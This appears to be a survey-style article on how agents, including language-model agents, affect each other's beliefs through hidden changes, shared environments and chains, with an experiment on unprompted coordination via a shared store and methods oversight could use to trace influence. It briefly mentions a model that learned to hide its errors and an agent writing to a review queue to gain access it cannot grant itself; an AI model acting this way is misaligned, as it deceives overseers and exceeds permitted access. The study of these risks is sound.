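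Baral and colleagues represent these beliefs with a set of possible worlds. Each world is linked, for each agent, to the worlds that agent would consider possible if it were in that world. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds linked for it to the actual one. At the start there are two worlds, one with the coin heads up and one with it tails up, and the box is closed in both.

Opening the box adds two worlds in which the box is open, and one of them becomes the actual world. The key-holder's and the watcher's links connect these new worlds to each other. The bystander's links lead from the new worlds back to the old ones, where the box is still closed.

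The peek adds another copy of the worlds. In this copy, the method deletes the key-holder's links between heads and tails, so the key-holder knows which side is up. The watcher keeps its links between the two, so it still doesn't know which side is up, but it knows that the key-holder does. The bystander's links again lead back to the worlds as they were before.

Baral and colleagues prove, under conditions that this example meets, that an oblivious agent's beliefs are the same after an action as before it. The bystander therefore ends up with two false beliefs, one because the box was opened and the other because the key-holder peeked and learned something nobody had known. The peek moved nothing, so a hidden change can be a change only in what another agent knows.

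An agent can also arrange who will notice its next action. In the full version of the example, the key-holder wants the watcher, but not the bystander, to know about the peek. It distracts the bystander, signals to the watcher to look, and then opens the box. The distraction affects only what the bystander perceives, but it lets the key-holder make the later changes without the bystander seeing them.

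The language assumes that the observers know who else is watching. *Action Language mA\*, with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) gives a later version of the language a new semantics that accounts for how observability changes for each agent.

Agents that look at something at different times can disagree about it and still share a common belief. In an example from *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), one agent peeks at a number and sees a 2, and another peeks later and sees a 1. Each continues to believe what it last saw. They disagree about the number, but both believe it is less than 3, and this can be a common belief.

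### When the change comes to light

Suppose the bystander turns round and sees the open box. In Baral and colleagues' language, looking removes an agent's links to worlds that conflict with what it sees. Before looking, the bystander considered only worlds where the box is closed, so no links remain. In this logic, an agent without links believes every statement, including contradictions. Baral and colleagues therefore use looking only to remove uncertainty and leave the correction of false beliefs to other work.

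There is still no established theory of how to make such corrections when one model represents the beliefs of several agents, according to Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*. They propose a set of requirements adapted from the standard ones for a single agent. For example:

- The agent must believe the new information afterwards.
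- If the information is not self-contradictory, the agent's beliefs must be consistent afterwards, and no other agent's beliefs may become inconsistent.
- If the information does not conflict with what the agent already believed, the agent must keep its old beliefs and add the new one with its consequences.

Thielscher and Son prove that a simple rule meets all their requirements for a single correction. If new information conflicts with the agent's beliefs, the rule discards every agent's beliefs about the world and then adds the new information. Under this rule, someone who opened the fridge and found no cake would also stop believing that there was milk, and so would everyone else in the house. Thielscher and Son consider this too drastic for practical use. They also construct a gentler method that goes through the worlds the agent considered possible and changes only the disputed fact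 and whatever follows from it.

### Side effects on what others believe

Klassen and colleagues study changes of this kind as a problem of AI safety. A side effect is a change that an agent causes although its objective neither asked for it nor ruled it out, and the usual example is a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. Klassen and colleagues call a side effect epistemic if it changes what others know or believe. It can take several forms:

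- An agent can create a false belief by giving out wrong information, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by secretly changing the world.
- It can create ignorance, for example by moving objects to places nobody else knows about.
- It can do harm by creating a true belief. Bob believes that the shopping mall is closed and stays at home. His virtual assistant tells him, correctly, that it is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

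One remedy adapts the method of "Be Considerate", which gives an agent a bonus on its last step for the reward that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. The method calculates this expected reward from the state alone, as V(s). That is not enough if the other agent, here a human, cannot see the whole state. Suppose a robot has moved the dishes to a different cupboard. A human who saw the move goes straight to the new cupboard, while one who did not goes to the old one first. The state is the same in both cases, but the expected rewards differ.

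The human's history of observations is not enough by itself either. Two humans who have seen nothing both start with the old cupboard, but only the one whose dishes are still there finds them. The history determines what the human does, and the state determines what comes of it. The value function therefore has to be V(h, s), where h is the human's history. The robot's reward is otherwise the same as in "Be Considerate", so on the last step it is

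α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(h, s′)

As before, α₁ and α₂ are the weights the robot gives to itself and to the human.

### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a human comes in. The robot can see everything, but the human cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not seen what the robot did. Each action carries a penalty of 1 for the agent that takes it.

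They compared their robot with two others. One had only its ordinary reward, and the other got a bonus for the human's expected reward, calculated as if the human could see everything. The figures show how much reward the human lost because of what the robot did.

| Experiment | The human's situation | Klassen and colleagues' method | Ordinary reward | Human assumed to see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
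| A | Needs the dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B | Needs the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Needs the dishes and will check only one cupboard | 0 | Cannot finish | 0 |
| D | Has to cross a wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | Needs the fridge, with expired food in a cupboard | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for cooking and can put them back in either cupboard. The human expects to find everything where it started. The robot does not know whether the human will want utensils or dishes, so it treats the two as equally likely.

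The robot with the ordinary reward left everything in the corner cupboard because this was quickest. The robot that assumed the human could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, where such a human could have reached it in the fewest steps. Only Klassen and colleagues' robot put each item back where it had been, which reduced its reward by 4.

The robot weights the human's cost by α₂ = 4.01 and its own by α₁ = 1. Leaving everything in the corner costs the human 7 if the goal is the dishes and nothing if it is the utensils, or 3.5 on average. The robot counts this as a loss of about 14, so it accepts a cost of 4 to avoid it. If α₂ were 1, the robot would do better to leave everything in the corner. The good results therefore depend both on the robot giving more weight to the human's effort than to its own and on it accounting for what the human can see.

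Experiment C also differs from A in that the robot wrongly expected the human to look in the other cupboard after finding the first one empty, but the human gave up. In both experiments, the human discovered the change on opening the cupboard. This led to a loss of 7 in A, while in C the human never found the dishes. Putting everything back avoided both losses, so the method did not need to predict correctly how the human would search.

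In experiment D, the human cannot see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. If the robot takes the shortest path, it knocks the sign over, and the human slips and loses 10. Klassen and colleagues' robot walked around the sign, for a loss of 2. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the robot that assumed the human could see everything failed here because it expected the human to see the water, so the sign seemed to make no difference.

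In experiment E, the human can see through an open cupboard door that there is food inside, but not that it has expired. The human loses 3 by going to eat it and another 5 by getting sick. Only Klassen and colleagues' robot took an extra step to close the door.

Only experiments A, B and C involve a hidden change of the kind in the bottom row of the original table. Moving the dishes also changes what the human gets by going to the right-hand cupboard, so it is outcome-level influence too. In D and E, the harm comes from what the robot lets the human see, since a fallen sign, for example, does not make the floor wetter. Epistemic side effects therefore occur in all three forms of influence.

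Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, so the experiments do not show that a robot could work out for itself how people will behave. The earlier version suggests that the robot could sample goals the human might have, find a good policy for each by reinforcement learning, and estimate the values from those policies. This would work only if the robot knew what the human can observe and the two had equivalent actions.

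The experiments also cover only the special case in which the human sees none of the robot's actions, so the history h is always empty. They do not test how the method handles a human who has seen some of the robot's actions but not others.

The method also has no explicit model of belief. It represents beliefs only through the policies that the human might follow. This makes it hard to represent a human whose goal is to find something out, and the method has no direct way to penalise the robot for creating a false belief. If B never went back for the cake, the robot could eat it without any penalty. This is reasonable if false beliefs are bad only when they lead to worse results, but Klassen and colleagues note that they could also be bad in themselves, much as Nagel regards the undiscovered betrayal. They also note that people find some false beliefs acceptable, such as a child's belief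 in the tooth fairy.

### When B only suspects a change

A hidden change can affect what B does even if A never makes it. Suppose again that a sound box is worth 10 and a damaged one 4, and that B thinks the box is damaged with probability 0.25. Fetching it is then worth

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

on average. If B can take another job that is certain to pay 9, it takes that job. It does so even when the box is sound, and then loses 1 because of damage that never happened.

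If B can inspect the box first, it fetches the box when it is sound and takes the other job when it is damaged. Its expected payoff is then

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 = 9.75

so B should be willing to pay up to 0.75 for the inspection. The value of inspecting depends on how likely B thinks damage is:

| Probability of damage | B's payoff without inspection | B's payoff with inspection | Value of inspection |
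|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.70 | 9.95 | 0.25 |
| 1/6 | 9.00 | 9.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 9.00 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |

Inspection is worth most when the probability of damage is 1/6, where B would otherwise be indifferent between fetching the box and leaving it. At lower probabilities, B would fetch the box without inspecting it, so inspection helps by letting B avoid the damaged boxes. If damage is more likely than 1/6, B would otherwise leave the box, and inspection lets it collect the undamaged ones. Even an unreliable inspection can help. At a damage probability of 0.25, one that missed a fifth of the damaged boxes would still be worth 0.5.

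When B takes the other job without inspecting, it earns 9 whatever A has done to the box. B makes this choice based on its estimate of A's policy, so A's actual action doesn't affect it. An honest A may therefore want an inspection as much as B does. If A earns a fee for each box that B collects, it loses the fee whenever B suspects damage, and it cannot change B's mind by being careful where B cannot see.

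Planning also gets harder when some changes may be hidden. In Shekhar and colleagues' system, the human takes a step only if it would work in every situation the human considers possible, and otherwise needs more information. In one problem with three cubes and opaque boxes, the researchers raised the number of actions the robot could take unseen from two to four. The largest number of situations the program had to consider at once rose from 7 to 14, and its running time rose from about 16 minutes to about three and a half hours.

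### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Economists study a similar problem, called hidden action or moral hazard. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do a job and sees the result but not the effort. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, asks when more information about the effort would allow a better contract than one based on the result alone.

Suppose a worker packs parcels for an employer who wants them packed carefully. If the worker is careful, 90 per cent of parcels arrive intact; otherwise, 60 per cent do. A payment of w gives the worker a utility of √w, so the worker is risk-averse. Being careful lowers the worker's utility by 1, and another job would give the worker a utility of 3.

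If the employer can see whether the worker is careful, a payment of 16 for careful work is enough, because √16 − 1 = 3. If the employer cannot see this, the worker can take the 16 and be careless. The employer has to pay more for an intact parcel than for a damaged one, and the cheapest way to do so is to pay 18.78 for an intact parcel and 1 for a damaged one:

- careful: 0.9 × √18.78 + 0.1 × √1 − 1 = 3
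- careless: 0.6 × √18.78 + 0.4 × √1 = 3

The worker now has no reason to be careless, but the average payment has risen by 1 to 17. The worker is no better off than before, since the extra 1 only makes up for the risk of being paid 1 when a well-packed parcel breaks by bad luck. An inspection that showed how carefully the worker had packed would be worth up to 1 per parcel to the employer.

If the worker did not mind risk, so that a payment of w was worth exactly w, the employer could pay 4.33 for an intact parcel and 1 for a damaged one. The average payment would be 4, the same as the employer would pay for care it could see. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise find that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain. Monitoring also brings no gain if the result leaves no doubt about what the agent did. Holmström therefore assumes a risk-averse agent.

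Imperfect information about effort can improve the contract, but only if it adds to what the result already shows. For example, if most of the other parcels on the same lorry broke too, the packing was probably not to blame. An employer who takes this into account exposes the worker to less risk.

The employer can work out from the contract that the worker will be careful, so unlike the person who expects to find the cake, it has no false belief. It still pays more than it would if it could observe the worker's care.

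The difficulty is greater when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. In *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) start from the usual view that pay has to share risk as well as reward work, and add that with several tasks it also influences how the worker divides effort between them. If the employer pays per parcel and cannot tell who caused any damage, a higher rate encourages faster, less careful packing. A fixed wage can then be better than paying for speed, even though speed is easy to measure. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes this as a move from models concerned only with pay for performance to models in which firms also make extensive use of non-monetary incentives.

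### Side effects that the acting agent cannot see

Sometimes A itself cannot observe what it has changed. Baral and colleagues give the example of a blind agent that flips a light switch. Another agent in the room sees the light come on, but the blind agent does not.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces many such side effects to models that leave out part of the environment. A self-driving car may drive through puddles at full speed and splash pedestrians because its model covers travel time and collisions but not splashing. The paper also distinguishes observing an effect from recognising that it is bad. A robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people object to scratches.

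Feedback can partly make up for an agent's inability to observe its side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent may never observe the side effect itself, only a penalty proportional to its severity. The agent learns to predict the penalty and then looks for a policy that avoids it. A limit called the slack determines how much of the assigned task's reward the agent may give up to do so. For example, if the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes, a car will accept a dry route of 22 minutes but not one of 25. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for serious dangers because it puts the task first.

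The agent has to be able to observe the conditions that lead to the side effect, even if it cannot observe the effect. Otherwise it may receive conflicting feedback about situations that look the same to it. Suppose A drives boxes over a bump. Half of them contain glass, but A cannot tell which. It receives a penalty of 6 for each box with glass that it drives over the bump and none for the others. Going around the bump carries a penalty of 4.

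| What A does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always drives over the bump | 3 |
| Always goes around it | 4 |
| Goes around it only with glass, once the boxes have labels | 2 |

If A averages the penalties, it drives over the bump every time and breaks all the glass. If it acts on the worst penalty it has received, it always goes around it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent's sensitivity to side effects depends on how it combines such signals. Labels would help A tell the boxes apart, but more feedback of the same kind would not.

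Feedback also depends on someone else noticing the effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback may be biased or late. If B reports only the damage it sees, A is penalized for visibly broken boxes but not for boxes damaged only on the inside. A may then learn to avoid only visible damage, for much the same reason that the model that installed CUDA learned to hide its errors. If B finds the damage weeks later, A may have handled the box many times by then and be unable to tell which action caused it.

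Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach, which does not require the agent to learn anything. A person makes small changes to the environment so that the agent does less harm, for example by rolling up a rug before a robot pushes a dirty box across the room. This requires someone who knows about the side effect and can change the surroundings. If neither A nor B can detect the damage, nobody can penalise or prevent it.

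## How do effects reach agents that nobody is keeping track of?

Suppose A leaves a crate in a corridor and B later has to walk around it. Three different gaps in knowledge are possible:

- A may not know that anyone uses the corridor.
- B may not know who left the crate.
- The warehouse manager, who oversees both, may have no record of A's crates or B's routes.

Each gap rules out a different remedy. If A does not track B, it cannot take B's goals into account, even with the method in "Be Considerate". If B does not know who acted, it has nobody to bargain with. The laundry, for example, blames its own boiler for the steelworks' soot. If the manager tracks neither agent, nobody can connect the delay to the crate. An agent that one party does not track may still be tracked by another, so A may know nothing about B even while the manager monitors B closely.

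### The farmer and the consumer

Two agents can depend on each other without either perceiving the other, as a farmer and a consumer do in *Kinds of influence between pairs of control units*. The farmer grows crops to earn money, and various other people get the food into shops. The consumer wants food, and buying it probably takes less time than growing it and depends less on the weather. A bad season still affects the price, but it would be a much bigger problem for someone living off a garden.

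The farmer cannot perceive any individual consumer. If consumers lose interest in a crop, the farmer sees only that other crops bring in more money. Yet if the farmer left to work in a car factory, the consumer would find it much harder to get food. An overseer who observed both people could notice this influence even though neither of them can see it.

Farmers have outcome-level influence on the consumer, because the same trip to the shop gets the consumer more food when farmers are at work. This influence also passes through the choices of everyone between the farm and the shop.

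According to the text, such mutual support should last where it does arise, because a unit that is doing well has little reason to change. *Interference and volatility in evolutionary agent based systems*, a thesis on agents that unintentionally get in each other's way, notes that the impact of such interference is still poorly understood.

### Traces in a shared environment

*Toward domain-independent formalization of indirect interaction* (Goldin and Keil, 2004) contrasts sending messages with indirect interaction, in which agents make and observe lasting changes to a shared environment. Because the changes last, the agents can be in different places and act at different times. The recipient is whichever agent comes across a change, so it need not be chosen in advance. An agent can also affect others this way without intending to.

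One example is foraging ants, which leave scent trails that other ants follow. Another is the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in computer science. The philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. A philosopher who picks up a fork sends no message, but the neighbour who shares it cannot eat until it is put back.

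A scent trail is perceptual influence because it changes what later ants perceive but leaves the food where it was. Taking a fork is outcome-level influence, like taking the only rowboat, because it removes one of the neighbour's possible actions.

The ants are also a standard example of stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "sign" and "work", to explain how termites build nests without a plan. A termite drops a scented pellet of mud, which prompts another termite to drop one nearby. Heylighen (2016) writes in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* that the trace left by one piece of work stimulates the next, whether the same agent or another does it. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* adds that the agents need not communicate, be present at the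 same time or even be aware of each other.

Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, turns this into a formal model. The shared environment, or medium, is in a state m. If A takes action a, the medium moves to

m′ = U(m, a)

where U is the update rule. B then receives the observation O(m′). A function P of this observation determines whether B acts at all, and a function R determines which action it takes. That action changes the medium again, and the cycle continues. B's response depends only on what it observes in the medium, so B can respond to A's action without knowing that A exists.

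In this model, a trace is any change to the medium that could affect a later observation. Damage inside a sealed box that nobody will ever open is not a trace. Stigmergy therefore covers only some of the ways A can affect an agent it does not track.

Some traces fade. The model represents this with a decay rule D, which the medium applies after each action:

m′ = D(U(m, a))

Suppose a scent mark starts at strength 8 and halves every hour, and ants follow marks with a strength of at least 1. The mark can attract ants for three hours. Without decay, it could affect any ant that passed by later.

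Blockchains are a medium without decay. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes programs that coordinate through a public record that all of them can read. For example, a pool holds two digital currencies and sets a price from the amounts it holds. A large trade moves this price away from the price elsewhere. A trading program detects the gap and makes a trade that corrects it, without exchanging a message with the original trader. Such programs can also harm each other. If several detect an open task at the same moment and try to claim it, one succeeds and the others pay a transaction fee for nothing. Old entries remain in the record and can keep prompting actions unless the software gives them an expiry date.

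Fading can also be a design choice. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes agents that improve a shared piece of work, guided by "pressures" on its regions. These pressures act like scent and weaken over time. The paper proves that the process settles under certain conditions by treating it as a potential game, in which changes in a single quantity track each agent's gain from changing its own action.

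Paredes García's general model also includes a result that helps determine what an overseer has to record. A simplified description of the medium is enough to predict how the agents will respond exactly when any two states with the same description prompt the same responses. Suppose a log records the text of each note in a warehouse but not its age, and B follows only notes less than an hour old. An overseer then can't predict from the log what B will do. At a minimum, the log must also record whether each note is more or less than an hour old. That is enough to predict B's present response, but predicting when B will stop following a note requires its exact age.

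### A store that no prompt described as shared

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as places where language-model agents coordinate through the traces they leave. In most experiments of this kind, including "Worse Together", the agents know that others exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no information about whether others existed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another affected each other through shared infrastructure.

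Each run of the experiment had four agents, all copies of the same model. Two of them each held half of a calculation. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. The other two had separate problems that they could solve alone.

The instructions described a store attached to the agent's workspace, where it could save intermediate results. An agent could list the names of the entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. No entry showed who had written it, and nothing in the instructions mentioned other agents. They did tell each agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". In that run, the pair did the following:

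1. Each agent listed the store and found it empty.
2. The first agent saved its sum, 34, and the second saved its sum, 39.
3. Each listed the store again and saw the other's entry.
4. Each read the other's entry.
5. After one more look at the store, both submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

This is perceptual influence. Submitting 1,326 would have been correct whatever the store contained, but the first agent could not have known the answer without the second agent's entry.

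Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows how many runs had each result in the original laboratory, leaving out runs that failed for technical reasons.

| Model | Runs | One of the pair wrote to the store | Some agent read another's entry | Both of the pair were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
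| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. Across the main study and a replication, a listing showed an agent an entry written by another agent in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent then read another's entry. In the 1,214 runs of the main study where no agent read another's entry, the two agents never both found the answer.

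### The private store and the missing sentence

A further test gave each agent its own private store, with exactly the same instructions. The test also included runs without the words about checking the workspace again. The results for GPT-6 Astra are below, out of 50 runs in each case, with the original laboratory's figure first and the replication's second.

| Store | Told to check again | One of the pair wrote | Some agent read another's entry | Both of the pair were correct |
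|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 49, 47 |
| Shared | No | 28, 23 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Private | No | 27, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Making the store private changed only who could see the entries, so the pair's success must have depended on sharing. In the original table, this change moves an agent's entry from the upper left cell to the lower left.

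The instruction to check again was ordinary advice about careful work, but it determined whether these agents affected one another. Each paired agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner usually wrote an entry one step later, so an agent had to look again to see it. With the instruction, 99 of the 100 paired agents in the original laboratory listed the store again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and most also stopped saving their own results, so there was often nothing to find.

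The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4 mini. Removing the instruction reduced the number of runs with a read across agents from 33 to 11 out of 50 in the original laboratory. The replication showed no clear effect.

In another test, the researchers put both halves of the answer in the store before the agents started. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in 100 runs, found the correct answer in all 50 runs in each laboratory. The other three models succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs in the original laboratory and in every valid run of the replication. A model that leaves no traces can still respond readily to traces left by others.

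### Accidental reads and the question of intent

Agents can also read each other's entries by accident. In the example above, the two agents with separate problems both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", and the later entry replaced the earlier one. The agent that had saved 52 then read back 77, decided that the stored value was wrong, and correctly submitted 52.

Such collisions can look like coordination. In one part of the replication, GPT-5 nano agents read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs without ever listing the store, though the pair never both found the answer. The agents often used names such as "calc" and "temp", and in 61 of these 76 reads the agent was returning to a name it had used itself. Excluding those 61 reads reduces the number of runs from 17 to 2.

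The experiment gives no sign that agents wrote entries for others to read, whether or not others used them. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote about as often in a private store as in a shared one, which is consistent with keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of the 381 paired agents in the original laboratory's main study that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none was a GPT-6 Astra agent.

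### How well the results held up

A second researcher replicated the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system. The two sides recorded digital fingerprints of their results before exchanging them, so that neither could change its figures afterwards. With the original wording, most models behaved much as before. GPT-5.4 mini agents read each other's entries in 7 of 28 valid runs, compared with 26 of 49 in the original. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 runs because it put several commands in one reply, which the program could not process.

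The models coordinated less with the second researcher's own wording. The GPT-6 Astra pair both found the answer in only 13 of 50 runs. But some models also ran with different settings, and a stricter program rejected every Claude Haiku 4.5 run because the model often wrote a sentence before its command. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the wording.

The original laboratory did most of its runs after its researcher had seen some early figures from the replication. The tests of the private store and the missing instruction do not have this weakness, because both sides fixed the design before running them.

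The tasks made coordination easier than it might be elsewhere, because they were short sums that named both halves of the calculation. These names gave the agents a common vocabulary, and 396 of the 615 reads across agents in the original laboratory used them. Each run also used copies of a single model. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores where agents are not meant to share, separate names within any store they share, and a log of who wrote each entry.

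### From A to C through B

An effect can reach agents beyond the first one that finds the trace. Suppose A writes a parcel's bay number in a stock file. B copies the number to a dispatch sheet, and C reads the sheet and fetches the parcel. If A writes the wrong number, C goes to the wrong bay.

A manager who checks one pair at a time may miss an effect that passes from A to C through B. A and B both work with the stock file, and B and C both work with the dispatch sheet. A and C share no file, so there seems to be no reason to check that pair.

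Basic noninterference, which compares what another agent sees with and without A's commands, detects this connection. Without A's command, B's command copies whatever was in the stock file before, so C may see a different sheet. But the test cannot allow this route while forbidding others. If the rule is that A must not affect C, the system fails the test even if B's job is to pass on A's numbers.

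Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version for chains, based on work by Haigh and Young. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address, which must stay readable, goes through a bypass. The side that receives the messages must be able to affect the side that sends them out, but only through these two components.

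The test uses a list of which agents may directly affect which others. To decide which commands to delete, it starts from what C sees and works back from the last command to the first. As it does so, it maintains a set of agents that may affect C by some permitted route, which at first contains only C. If the agent that gave a command may directly affect anyone in the set, the test keeps the command and adds that agent to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the command.

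Suppose A may affect B and B may affect C, but A may not affect C directly. A writes "bay 3" in the stock file, B copies it to the sheet, and A then changes the file to "bay 5" before C looks.

| Command, latest first | May this agent affect anyone in the set? | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes "bay 5" | No | Deleted | C |
| B copies the number to the sheet | Yes, C | Kept | B, C |
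| A writes "bay 3" | Yes, B | Kept | A, B, C |

The system passes if, for every possible sequence, deleting the command doesn't change what C sees. In this sequence, C sees "bay 3" either way. If the sheet updated itself whenever the stock file changed, C would see "bay 5", and the system would fail because A's second command would have affected what C sees without any action by B.

Whether a particular action can reach C therefore depends on the order of the actions as well as on which pairs are permitted. A's second number, for example, comes too late for B to pass it on.

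B could pass this test by copying every number without checking any of them. Rushby treats what the middle components must do as a separate problem.

Both versions also hold B's commands fixed. Suppose B reads the stock file and types the number into the sheet by hand. If the basic test deletes A's commands, B's typed number stays in the sequence, so C sees the same sheet. The test finds no influence, even though B would have typed something else if A had written a different number. A's influence on C through B is mediated influence, which often occurs in chains of people or AI agents because they decide what to pass on.

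### Mapping who can write what others read

Another approach maps the routes along which influence could travel, without predicting what each agent will do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a graph for companies that use many AI agents. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second can read. Two agents that can send each other messages can have arrows in both directions.

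If the graph has an arrow from A to B and another from B to C, it shows an indirect path from A to C, even though A and C share no file. The graph can also reveal influence over decisions. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent wants access to a restricted resource and cannot grant it to itself, but it can write to the review queue of the agent that decides on access. Examining each agent's permissions separately might not show this problem.

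The graph contains only arrows that the company considers important enough. Parisel measures this by how far apart the resources lie in the company's structure. The basic distance between two resources is

2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the level of the smallest division that contains both, counting the whole company as level 0. Two resources in the same department at level 2 are 1/32 apart, while two that have only the whole company in common are 1/2 apart. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. For agents that share a resource, the score of an arrow is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The arrow appears if its score reaches a threshold that the company chooses.

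This threshold can hide a chain. Suppose A can write only to a stock file in the finance department, and B can read only that file. B can write only to a dispatch sheet in engineering, which is the only thing C can read. Each pair shares only one file, so both arrows have a score of 0 and disappear at any threshold above 0. The chain still leads from finance to engineering. Parisel's method also limits how widely one agent's permissions may spread, but B would pass under the limit in the paper's example. Parisel leaves exchanges through a single shared file to ordinary access controls, which examine permissions one at a time. A threshold of 0 would reveal the chain, but it would also include every other shared file.

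More often, the graph overstates influence, as Parisel acknowledges. It shows what permissions allow rather than what agents do. Suppose A writes prices that B reads, and B writes a cleaning rota that C reads. The graph has a path from A to C even if the prices have no effect on the rota. The graph also leaves out timing, so it would show the same path if B had finished the rota before A wrote anything. Its estimate of what A might achieve includes everything B and C are allowed to do, although A may have no way to make them do it.

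The store experiment shows how large the difference can be. With a threshold of 0, the graph for the four agents has twelve arrows, one in each direction between every pair. The graph is the same for all nine models, whether the agents read each other's entries in every run or in none. Removing the instruction to check again doesn't change the graph either, though it reduced the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra's agents read entries from 50 to 1.

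The graph is still useful for deciding what to separate. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents had no effect on each other until the researchers filled the store, after which the agents used what they found there. An arrow that has carried no influence so far may carry some after a change in the model or its instructions.

### What an overseer would have to trace

After something goes wrong, an overseer needs to know which routes influence took. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change as they work, describes how a note stored by one assistant can become shared background for a team and then an instruction for another agent. To trace the note's influence, the overseer has to find out which agent wrote it, which agents received it, where they relied on it and what they produced as a result.

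According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), corrupt information can spread through a shared memory faster than separate checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts the memory. The survey proposes that writing to a shared memory should never silently widen the group of agents to which a piece of information applies.

Logs that record who wrote and read each file would help trace the early steps. If the stock file contains a wrong number, a log can show that B read it. But once B has copied the number into the dispatch sheet, the log lists B as the author of that entry, and correcting the stock file does not correct the sheet. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* finds that existing work does not yet show how to list everything affected, undo what agents have already produced, or notify the users of other agents.

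## How is influence measured, and which forms does each measure miss?

A log can show that B read a file, but not whether reading it changed B's actions or how well B fared. Researchers measure such changes by comparing B's actions, next state or expected payoff with what they would have been if A had acted differently. In the warehouse, these comparisons give very different results.

### Comparing B's actions

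Jaques and colleagues compare B's actions in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If p(b | a) is the probability that B takes action b after A takes action a, the influence of a is

influence(a) = Σ_b p(b | a) · ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here p(b) is the probability that B does b, averaged over everything A might have done and weighted by how often A does each, with everything else that B's choice depends on held fixed. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information, which is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

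Suppose the parcel is on the left, and A is equally likely to do nothing or cover the lamp. B goes left for certain if it sees the lamp and picks a bay at random if it does not. On average, B goes left with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. The influence of each action is then:

- doing nothing: 1 × ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 nats
- covering the lamp: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144 nats

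The average is 0.216 nats. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's.

Doing nothing scores twice as high as covering the lamp because the formula measures distance from B's average behaviour, not from what B would do if left alone. The scores therefore depend on how often A covers the lamp. If A covers it once in a hundred times, covering it scores 1.96 nats and doing nothing scores 0.005. If A always covers it, covering it scores zero, although B still loses 5 on average.

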